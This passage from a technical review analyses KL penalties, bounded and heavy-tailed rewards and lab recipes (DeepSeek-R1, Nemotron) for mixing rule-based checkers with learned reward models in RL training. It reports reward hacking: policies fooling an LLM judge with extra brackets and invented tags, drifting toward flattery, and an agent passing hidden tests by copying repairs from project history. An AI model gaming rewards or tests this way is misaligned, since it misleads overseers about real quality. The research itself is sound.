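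The cap exists only if R exists, but a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed limits. One remedy is to use a probability, which always lies between 0 and 1, as the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the response to a reference response.

The cap on how much likelier a response can become is tighter for checkers. If the reference model answers correctly with probability p and the reward is 0 or 1, the optimum multiplies each correct answer's probability by less than 1/p, whatever β is. On a training question that the reference model gets right half the time, that probability can at most double. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the limiting case, in which there is no penalty and the reference model restricted to its correct answers is an optimum. Maximizing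 a reward model's score without a penalty would put all the probability on the top-scoring response.

This is a theoretical reason to drop the penalty in checker-only training, as several developers recently have. The argument is weaker in practice because training treats any wrong answer the checker accepts as correct, and because the unpenalised objective has many optima, most of them far from the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it.

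### Where real runs depart from the formula

Group normalisation cancels a raw reward weight on prompts with one scorer, and it also makes β act like β × s, where s is the group's standard deviation. With β = 0.1, β × s is 0.094 for the bakery replies and 0.007 for the near-tied group, whose scores lay between 2.9 and 3.1. If s stayed fixed, a score difference of 0.1 in the near-tied group would multiply the better reply's probability relative to the other's by over a million, compared with 2.7 without normalisation. But s changes with the policy, so the run has no single fixed objective and the formula gives no exact answer.

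The formula describes only the optimum, which a run that stops early may not reach. A run with w = 1 and β = 0.1 has the same optimum as one with w = 0.1 and β = 0.01, but under plain gradient ascent the second moves towards it at a tenth of the speed. A weight limit can therefore protect a short run even when it doesn't change the optimum. When β is tiny, the number of steps and the learning rate are the main limits on how far the policy moves.

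A third departure comes from the code that computes the penalty. Summing over all possible responses is impossible, so trainers estimate the divergence from the sampled ones. GRPO adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this gives the gradient of a different penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models swapped. Its optimum is

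$$\pi^*_{\text{swap}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential cap no longer applies. Suppose that a flattering phrase which the reference model writes once in a million replies scores 1, everything else scores 0, and β is 0.1. Under the intended penalty, the optimum uses the phrase in 2.2% of replies. Under the swapped one, it uses the phrase in 90%. The swapped divergence averages over what the reference model writes, so it charges the policy for abandoning those responses and hardly at all for adding a new one.

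The table gives the usual estimates, with d standing for the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y).

| Estimate | Added to the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| d (K1) | Intended gradient | Zero on average, so no penalty |
| ½d² (K2) | Not compared | Intended gradient |
| e⁻ᵈ − 1 + d (K3, used in GRPO) | Biased gradient | Gradient of the swapped penalty |

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reach the same conclusions about the loss column. The second also proposes a hybrid with K3's value and K2's gradient. The table treats a response as one choice, but a model writes it token by token. Tang and Munos show that penalties added to the loss at each token give at best part of the gradient for the whole response, because they leave out how an early token affects later ones.

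In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models on math with K1 and K3, placing each in either the reward or the loss. K3 in the reward led to collapse, K1 in the loss was often unstable, and K1 in the reward gave the best final models. All of their rewards came from checkers, which leave little room for the failure in the flattery example. A developer using a reward model has more reason to check which penalty the training library actually applies.

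### What the penalty leaves open

Even a correctly computed penalty limits only how far the policy moves from the reference model, not how much harm it does. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small KL divergence keeps hacks rare only if they were already rare in the reference model. If the reference model does something in a share q of its replies, a policy that always does it must diverge by at least ln(1/q) nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Flattering the user in every reply therefore requires at least 2.3 nats if the reference model flatters in one reply in ten, and at least 6.9 if it does so in one in a thousand. Ordinary models already show some sycophancy, so a policy can become sycophantic without diverging much.

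Averaging KL over a batch causes a further problem in a mixed run. Some trainers adjust β automatically to hold the batch's average KL near a target. Suppose nine prompts in ten are checkable and the average is 1 nat. The checkable prompts could be at 0.2 nats and the open-ended ones at 8.2, which is enough to turn a trick that appears in one response in 3,000 into one that appears in all of them. A fixed β penalizes each response separately, but a developer watching only the average would still miss this shift.

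The formula also assumes that training can adjust the responses to each prompt independently. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes advice more confident can make math solutions more confident too, and vice versa. The trainer never computes the penalty on prompts that resemble nothing in the training set.

Some runs, including DeepSeek-R1's, replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. If each period reaches its optimum, the first gives π_ref·exp(wr/β), up to the normalising constant, and the second multiplies that by exp(wr/β) again. After i periods the result is

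$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,w r(y)/\beta}$$

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resetting the reference model to the current policy each period leads, after i periods, to the policy that one run with β/i would reach. At β = 0.1, ten periods raise the cap on the policy's probability ratio to the original reference from e¹⁰ to e¹⁰⁰. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves away from the original reference, but no longer keeps it close. The same is true when the reference model is a moving average of the policy, as in *EMA Policy Gradient*, because that reference also moves.

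The equivalence holds at the optimum, but it did not hold during training in a summarisation experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, who used a larger reward model as the judge of true quality. A 1-billion-parameter policy won 62% of comparisons with the reference summaries when the reference model was fixed and 78% when it was reset, and no weaker β matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long training between resets, which settles the policy in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. A moving reference can therefore help, but not by limiting the policy's total movement.

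### A separate β for each source

In a mixed run, these results favour giving each source k its own coefficient and weight:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[w_k r_k(x,y)] - \beta_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

where p_k is the source's share of the prompts. In code, this means looking up β by the label that the router already reads. The checkable part can take a β of zero or close to it, and perhaps a moving reference. The learned part needs a larger β and a fixed reference model. The two settings for the learned part do different jobs: w_k/β_k sets how far its replies would eventually move, and w_k sets how much of the shared update they supply along the way.

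Ackermann and colleagues provide some evidence for the split. They trained small models on grade-school math, once with a rule-based reward and once with a language model as judge. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Model size | Reward | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Rule | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.5 billion | Judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Rule | 72.9% | 72.4% |
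| 1.5 billion | Judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty reduced accuracy or made no difference. With the judge, the larger model collapsed without the penalty, and the policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. These were separate runs, so they do not show how two coefficients interact when both apply to one network. Shah and colleagues, however, found that a small penalty did help checker-only training, stabilising it when the responses came from an out-of-date copy of the policy, as they do in many large runs.

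Monitoring should also separate checkable prompts from those scored by the reward model. A developer can log KL, reward and response length for each group, and also measure KL on a fixed set of prompts that belongs to neither. If KL rises on checkable prompts while their reward stays flat, that would suggest that training on the learned reward is changing the model's behavior on those prompts too.

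### Heavy-tailed reward error

The cap above requires a bounded reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers the unbounded case. It writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL allowance, however small, some policy reaches the target within the allowance. If V is light-tailed, that policy's true value is almost the same as the reference model's.

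The construction is simple. The policy behaves like the reference model, except that with probability c/t it writes a response scoring above t. This adds about c to the average reward and costs roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

With c = 10 and a heavy tail, P(U > t) = t⁻³, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0024 nats at t = 100,000, for the same gain. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, it is about 10 nats at both thresholds. In the heavy-tailed case, the normalising constant Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimum does not define a policy.

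Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and searched for token sequences that one model, Starling 7B, would score unusually highly. The best sequence was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence, but it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out better exploits.

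Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, but assuming only that the error averages zero at every level of V is not enough. In their counterexample, which meets this weaker condition, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting ever higher scores does not make expected V grow without limit, because the highest scores belong to middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0, but it is 1, because among those middling responses, the ones with V just below 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. They suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why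 policies over-optimise even light-tailed reward models.

Two answers to the heavy-tailed case exist. One is to bound the reward. Group normalisation does this in effect, because no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G−1), or 3.9 for 16 responses, however extreme the score. A trainer that only subtracts the mean has no such protection. The other answer is a stricter penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

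$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]$$

This penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting it to a fixed amount keeps the gain in measured reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem limits how much the score can inflate, but it does not show that the remaining gain reflects true value. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so for their experiments they had to create heavy tails artificially by raising scores to powers of up to 10. Heavy-tailed rewards are therefore a theoretical danger that has not been confirmed in practice, and bounding the reward is a simple precaution.

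### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from an assumption that is easier to test. Suppose that, on responses from the reference model, the measured reward has a correlation of ρ > 0 with the true reward. Let g be the policy's gain in measured reward and g\* its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference model. Then for any policy that writes only responses the reference model could write,

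$$g^* \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\Big]$$

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. The theorem doesn't assume independence or light tails. It suggests penalising the square root of χ² with a coefficient of σ√(1−ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward, so the penalty can be weaker when the reward model is better.

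To illustrate how much the bound guarantees, suppose the measured scores follow a normal distribution and a simple policy writes only the top-scoring half, tenth or hundredth of the reference model's replies.

| Replies kept | χ² | Measured gain g | Guaranteed g\*, ρ = 0.7 | Guaranteed g\*, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.40 |
| Best tenth | 9 | 1.75 | −0.55 | +0.50 |
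| Best hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −6.3 | −1.9 |

A negative figure means the true reward could have fallen. Keeping the best hundredth takes only 4.6 nats of KL, so a run of ordinary length can easily go beyond the range where the theorem guarantees anything. But the bound is a worst case. If the true and measured rewards were jointly normal with ρ = 0.7, keeping the best tenth would raise the true reward by 1.2 standard deviations.

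Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the KL and χ² penalties. For a response that training has made 22,000 times more likely, the logarithm in the KL penalty is 10, while the ratio in χ² is 22,000. In their language-model test, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the starting policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. That difference is smaller than the spread between KL runs, so the test is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for switching from KL to χ².

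For single replies, it makes no difference whether the penalty compares responses or the situations that the model's actions lead to. It does matter for agents that take many steps, because a small change in each action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone give almost no guarantee for such agents. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the assumption about correlation but trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with it, and the developer still has to supply the correlation ρ.

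### Learning the weight instead of fixing it

A developer may know roughly how high a reward can go before it stops being useful, without knowing which w or β will stop it there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use that level as the setting. Their most successful variant keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while holding the average of each reward i at a chosen level θ_i:

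$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \theta_i\big)$$

The multipliers μ_i are the weights, and training adjusts them. A reward's weight rises while the reward is below its level and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. With one reward, the solution is π_ref·exp(μr), normalised. This is the same family of policies as before, with μ in place of w/β, so the method finds that ratio automatically but does not find a new kind of optimum.

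In a small experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to continue everyday dialogues using a mixed reward. One part was a fixed formula for word overlap with a stored reply, and the other came from a trained classifier of the speaker's intent. To find the levels, they trained policies on one reward at a time and recorded the reward at which a set of held-out quality measures began to fall. The two rewards were correlated, and levels chosen jointly worked better than levels chosen separately. Constrained training beat fixed weights tuned with the same number of runs, and it stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the levels 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

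The constraint is attractive for a mixed run because the reward model's weight would drop once its score reached the level, even as solved math problems stop contributing to the update. But it applies to an average, so some prompts could go far past the useful range while others stay below it. The standard theory also guaranteed only that the policy and weights averaged over training approach a solution, not that the final ones do. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap with a method whose final policy converges. Finding the levels still takes a lot of compute. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model built on a language model, which meant repeating unpenalised runs, scoring them with a stronger model, and then choosing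 the most cautious level.

### The unknown reward error

Each guarantee depends on the tail of the error, the correlation ρ or the level θ, all of which involve the true reward. Developers can measure some of this by sampling scores to see whether the measured reward has a heavy tail, and by collecting new labels on the reference model's replies to estimate ρ. But training then moves the policy towards replies that the reference model seldom writes, where labels are scarce and the reward model's errors matter most.

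Labels are also not the true reward. If labellers like flattery, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees progress on a standard that rewards flattery. Favouring flat regions of the reward does not guard against this either. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only sharp peaks, and that a reward model could be wrong over a wide, flat area. This might happen if praise raises the score on nearly every prompt.

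A developer can measure the reward model's error on the policy's replies only by sampling those replies during training and having people, or a stronger model, judge them by a standard that the reward model did not learn from. Moskovitz and colleagues list the need for access to such judgments as a weakness of every method they compared, with or without constraints.

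## What laboratories report about their own mixed runs

Few groups outside large companies can afford a full-scale mixed run, so much of the public evidence comes from the technical reports that companies publish with their models. These reports give settings and results that small experiments cannot. But companies write them to present a product, and each one usually describes a finished recipe that differs from the previous one in many ways. DeepSeek has given the fullest account, including a case where the learned reward did damage. NVIDIA has described its Nemotron models in enough detail to show how its use of reward models changed between 2025 and October 2026.

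### How DeepSeek divided the reward

DeepSeek was already mixing rewards in DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model it released in December 2024. Its reinforcement learning covered coding, math, writing, role-play and question answering. Rules scored responses to prompts that had a fixed answer or a set of tests, and a reward model scored the others. If a question had a reference answer in free wording, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. Otherwise, as with a story, it judged the response on its own. DeepSeek trained the reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score, and says this reduces the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

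The company was stricter with R1, the reasoning model that followed, and did not use reward models on reasoning tasks during reinforcement learning. It had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes compute and complicates the run.

R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning. The first used checkers and the reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then carried out another round of supervised training on about 800,000 example responses, three-quarters of them to reasoning problems. The second stage of reinforcement learning was the mixed run, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives its reward as a sum:

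$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The run mixes checkers and reward models across prompts, and each prompt's reward includes only some of the terms in the sum. A math problem gets the accuracy and format terms. A general prompt gets the format term and a score from one of two reward models, for helpfulness or for safety, depending on which dataset it came from.

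The language term, the share of words in the target language, applies to both kinds of prompt, and DeepSeek adds it directly to the rest of the reward. Group normalisation can turn a small difference in this term into a large difference in advantage. Suppose four responses to a math problem are all correct and well formatted, and their language shares are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, the same as if the last had been the only wrong answer. When DeepSeek tested the term on a 7-billion-parameter model, math scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. The magnified penalty for a few foreign words may partly explain the drop in programming scores.

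### The two reward models

DeepSeek-V3 judged each of the helpfulness reward model's 66,000 response pairs four times. DeepSeek randomised the order of the two responses because language models tend to favour a response for its position. It averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model could not learn to prefer longer replies.

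During the run, this reward model scored only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to judge the answer's usefulness to the user while interfering as little as possible with the policy's reasoning.

The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scored each response on its own instead of comparing two, and the score covered the reasoning as well as the answer, since harmful content can appear in either. However, scoring the reasoning may teach a policy to leave objectionable material out of its reasoning without changing what it does.

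Length may be a weak point in this set-up. DeepSeek trained both models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the policy could write up to 32,768 tokens in the first stage. DeepSeek set no length limit for the helpfulness model's scoring, but that model probably stayed within the lengths it was trained on because it scored only final answers, which are usually short. The safety model scored whole responses, so it may have scored texts several times longer than any it was trained on.

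### Why the preference rewards ran for only 400 steps

The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. The company explains that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking.

The other limits on the policy were loose. The first stage used a β of 0.001 and a moving reference model. GRPO's clipping range was also unusually wide, so training stopped reinforcing a good response only after it had become eleven times as likely as when the policy wrote it. DeepSeek kept most of these settings for the second stage. If it also kept the 400-step reset schedule, the reference model moved at step 1,600, three-quarters of the way through the period with preference rewards. The main protection was therefore the short duration of that period.

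If each step still covered 32 prompts, the last 400 steps could cover 12,800 prompts, including the reasoning problems. DeepSeek had collected 78,000 general prompts (66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for safety), so the policy would have seen at most about a sixth of them.

DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values made the responses incoherent. A lower temperature makes the policy choose its more probable words more often, so it produces less of the strange text on which a reward model is likely to be wrong. It also makes the responses to one prompt more alike, which produces more of the near-ties that group normalisation magnifies.

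The evidence for stopping early is a single figure, in which the reward rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases or inaccuracies in the helpfulness model.

The figure only partly supports that explanation. A helpfulness score isn't meant to measure skill at competitive programming, so a drop on Codeforces does not prove that the policy was earning reward without becoming more helpful. The chat replies may have improved while the updates damaged programming ability, since both depend on the same weights. DeepSeek would need people to judge chat replies from several points in the run to tell these cases apart. In describing the figure, DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the run included programming prompts with a checker, which might have slowed the decline.

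Under either explanation, the figure shows that training on the learned reward in a mixed run can damage a checkable skill even as that reward improves. A developer watching only the reward would have missed the damage, so tests of checkable skills need to continue for as long as the reward model is active.

The choice of 400 steps has less support. DeepSeek gives no results for 200 or 800 steps with the same reward model, so 400 is a setting that worked once, not a measured limit. A better reward model might allow more steps, and a smaller or more biased one might allow fewer.

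### What changed over R1's mixed stage

DeepSeek tested the model before and after the second stage:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Chat replies, with a language model as judge | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Harder chat prompts, with a language model as judge | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | Instructions that a program can check | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 78.1 | 79.8 |
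| Codeforces | Competition programming (rating) | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| C-SimpleQA | Factual questions in Chinese | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Chat improved the most, and math and programming did not get worse. The first stage had raised AIME from 59.0 to 74.0, while ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Training on checkers in that stage had done little for open-ended replies, so the company had good reason to add a reward model.

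However, these scores cover the whole stage, and preference rewards were active only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. The rise on Codeforces may have come entirely from the first 1,300 steps. The score may even have fallen slightly after that, which only a test at step 1,300 would show.

The ArenaHard gain is probably also somewhat inflated. DeepSeek-V3 used ArenaHard's prompt format when it judged the pairs for the helpfulness model. Training therefore pushed the policy towards responses preferred by a judge with much the same instructions as the benchmark's, although the benchmark used a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the 17-point gain may reflect the preferences of such judges. The 5-point gain on IF-Eval is smaller but harder to dismiss, because a program checks whether responses follow the instructions.

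DeepSeek says that large-scale reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build. For those tasks it used supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

### NVIDIA starts with separate stages

Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2025, was the first that NVIDIA trained on many environments at once, each a set of tasks with its own scorer. The environments included competition math, programming, science questions, structured output and the use of software tools. Language models acted as judges in only two environments, where they assessed answers about long documents and whether the policy had followed complex instructions. Preference training was a separate stage, with checker training before and after it.

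For the preference stage, NVIDIA built a generative reward model from Qwen3-235B, an open model about eight times as large as Nano. This grader reads a conversation and two replies, reasons about them, and gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first reply is far better. NVIDIA trained the grader by reinforcement learning too, using a fixed rule for the reward. The reward is minus the total distance between the grader's three numbers and the labelled ones, with another 10 subtracted if the judgment is badly formatted. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the grader answers 3, 3 and 3, its reward is −3.

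NVIDIA arranged the 16 replies to a prompt in a circle, compared each with the next, and averaged the two scores each reply received. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but a reply's score may depend on which two replies it is compared with.

As training went on, the policy wrote longer and longer responses. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the reward model did not see, so NVIDIA does not count it as reward hacking. The company compares it to a model spending more effort to earn a better score, but points out that ordinary chat prompts rarely need extensive reasoning. To shorten it, NVIDIA added a term to each reply's reward:

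$$0.5\,\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\Big), \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

Here ℓ_i is the length of the reply's reasoning and N is the number of replies in the group. For lengths of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens, the adjustments are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. A second term of the same form applies to the length of the answer. NVIDIA could also give a bonus to the shortest reply if its quality score was near the top of the group. It reports that responses became 30% less wordy with no loss of accuracy.

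This term has the same weakness as group normalisation. It always scores the shortest and longest reasoning in a group half a point apart, even if their lengths are 1,000 and 1,010 tokens. When the quality scores are close, a trivial difference in length can therefore determine which reply the update favours.

### From Super to a joint stage in Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA's next model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, did have a mixed run. Its main stage covered 21 environments, including chat and safety, and used the generative reward model throughout. NVIDIA also gave this reward model written principles to apply, so that it could guide the policy's behaviour on subjects such as safety and the model's own identity. After a separate stage for software engineering, NVIDIA still finished with a stage of only preference training.

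In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Generative reward models helped, but "substantial failure cases" remained. NVIDIA's earlier reward models had started from a model less than half the size of Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, so the company built a new one from Ultra itself.

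NVIDIA then ran several rounds of preference training on a separate copy of the policy that specialised in chat. After each round, it tested the copy on internal benchmarks and collected new data to address the weaknesses it found. Because the reward model could follow new principles, NVIDIA could correct some problems without retraining it. The company later merged this copy and other specialists into the main model by distillation, which trains one model to match the word-by-word predictions of others.

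*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes the most direct combination. The main reinforcement-learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super runs checker training and preference training together, and the code sends each environment's samples to the matching checker or reward model. Each update used 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. Responses were limited to 80,000 tokens at first and 128,000 later. After 120 updates, NVIDIA used the resulting model as the starting point for a new set of specialists.

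In describing this stage, the company does not give a KL coefficient or say what share of prompts went to the reward model. It reports a large reduction in "KL error", but that term refers to a mismatch between the software that writes the responses and the software that trains on them, not to a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Another developer could therefore copy the routing, but not the balance between the two rewards.

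For one of the new specialists, which concentrated on chat, NVIDIA had the reward model compare each of the policy's 16 replies with a fixed reply from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rather than with one another. A reply's score therefore no longer depended on whether it was compared with a weak or strong reply from the same policy. NVIDIA also replaced the reward model's single overall score with the average of its scores on several criteria. This may make it harder for a reply to score well through charm alone, as long as the criteria do not all favour the same flattering style.

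The table compares the recipes. Sizes are total parameters of the reward model relative to the policy.

| Model | Learned scorer and its relative size | Where it ran | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reward model, same size | Same stage as the checkers | Reasoning included in its training data |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Helpfulness and safety models, same size | Beside the checkers for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Short duration, pairs of matched length |
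| Nemotron 3 Nano | Generative, 8 times as large | Separate stage | Length control |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Generative, twice as large | Beside the checkers, then alone | Written principles |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, chat specialist | Generative, same size | Separate from the main stage | Larger reward model, new data each round |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, chat specialist | Generative, 4.6 times as large | After a joint main stage | Fixed opponent, average over criteria |

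No row lists a KL penalty as the main safeguard. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which trains the finished model further, has no KL term in any of its five runs. Its protections are in the reward instead. In the tool-use run, a response normally earns the share of the required criteria that it meets, minus a deduction for forbidden content. If it causes an unrequested side effect, its reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25.

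An agent that does harm can't earn a reward above zero, whatever share of the criteria it meets. If it completes the whole task but also deletes someone's files, it earns no more than an agent that achieves nothing and does no harm. An attempt to break into the system behind the task earns −0.25 regardless of what else the agent did. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so these penalties keep their intended size.

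Explicit penalties are easier to understand than a KL coefficient and do not limit useful changes in behaviour, but they cover only unwanted behaviour that the developer has foreseen and can detect. A KL penalty is less precise, but it also restrains hacks the developer has not foreseen. Neither is therefore a good substitute for the other on open-ended prompts, where it is hard to list in advance all the ways a reply could get a high score from the reward model without helping the user.

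### Does training on everything at once reduce reward hacking?

In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on the Nano, Super and Ultra models, NVIDIA claims that training on different tasks simultaneously is more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall than its earlier method of training on them in separate stages. If so, mixing would itself help prevent reward hacking, and DeepSeek might not need to wait until late in training to introduce preference rewards.

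The published support is thin. The white paper's training curves for Nano show scores on several benchmarks rising steadily, so one run can improve many skills together. The curves do not measure reward hacking, which would require comparing the reward with an independent judgment of the same responses, and they include no staged run for comparison.

The curves also provide little evidence about what happens when a general reward model is added, because they come from a run dominated by checkers. The white paper lists chat among the tasks that the series trains on simultaneously, but Nano's preference training took place in a separate stage.

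NVIDIA compared training on all environments at once with training on only one. It found that training on a single environment often damaged other skills beyond recovery in Nano and caused severe regressions in Super. This is useful evidence against narrow training, but the comparison doesn't cover training in a sequence of stages, and worse scores on other tasks are not the same as reward hacking.

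The claim could still be partly true, because a mixed run penalises exploits that also damage checkable skills. A policy that became worse at programming while scoring well with the helpfulness model, as in DeepSeek's figure, would lose reward on programming prompts in the same batch. But this protects only against exploits that harm performance on checkable tasks. Warm praise for the bakery plan doesn't lower the policy's reward on the train question, so the checkers do nothing to discourage the flattery.

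Dilution could also make mixed runs look safer than they are. NVIDIA found with Ultra that as it added environments, each one supplied only a small part of every batch and its learning signal weakened. A weaker signal slows the learning of exploits as well as skills. If a policy needs a certain number of reward-model prompts to discover a hack, mixing in other prompts will delay the discovery without preventing it. A fair test would start mixed and unmixed runs from the same model, use the same prompts and reward model, and compare the runs after equal numbers of reward-model prompts. People whose judgments were not used to train the reward model would then rate the replies.

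NVIDIA attributes the growing exploitation it later saw in Ultra to capable policies and weak reward models, and it responded by building a stronger reward model. Because the exploitation appeared during preference training, it could also mean that preference training is riskier when it runs separately. But NVIDIA continued to train on preferences separately in every generation, even after moving to a joint main stage, so joint training has evidently not made the separate training unnecessary.

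In one run, NVIDIA used a reward model to guard against the side effects of training with checkers. The run trained a specialist model for instruction-following and factual accuracy on tasks with strict formats, changing instructions and questions on which it should admit uncertainty. NVIDIA added preference data to prevent "behavioral collapse" and overfitting to these tasks. A policy trained only on such tasks might become terse, rigid or too quick to say that it doesn't know, and a reward model can penalise that even when its responses pass every checker.

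Checkers also need protection from exploitation. When NVIDIA trained another specialist to repair software, an agent could pass the hidden tests by copying the correct repair from the project's later history. The company deleted that history from the agent's working copy and blocked commands that could download it again. A reward model's errors are harder to remove because they lie in its learned judgments rather than in a file that a developer can delete.

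The two companies' practices differ less than their statements suggest. DeepSeek's preference rewards also ran alongside checkers, but for only 400 updates. NVIDIA's joint stage for Nemotron 3.5 provided a starting point after 120 updates, at a similar learning rate. Each NVIDIA update used 16 times as many responses, so its policy trained on about 980,000 responses, compared with 205,000 for DeepSeek's. But a larger batch mainly makes the direction of each update more reliable and does not move the policy 16 times as far. Neither run shows that a policy can safely train on a general reward model for thousands of updates.

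### Chat scores and human votes for Nemotron 3.5

The results for Nemotron 3.5 Super are for the final model, after the joint stage, the separate specialists and distillation, so they don't show the effect of any single part of that process. They do allow a comparison between a language model's judgments of replies and human votes. NVIDIA's own chat benchmark uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, while Text Arena, a public ranking, collects people's votes between pairs of replies.

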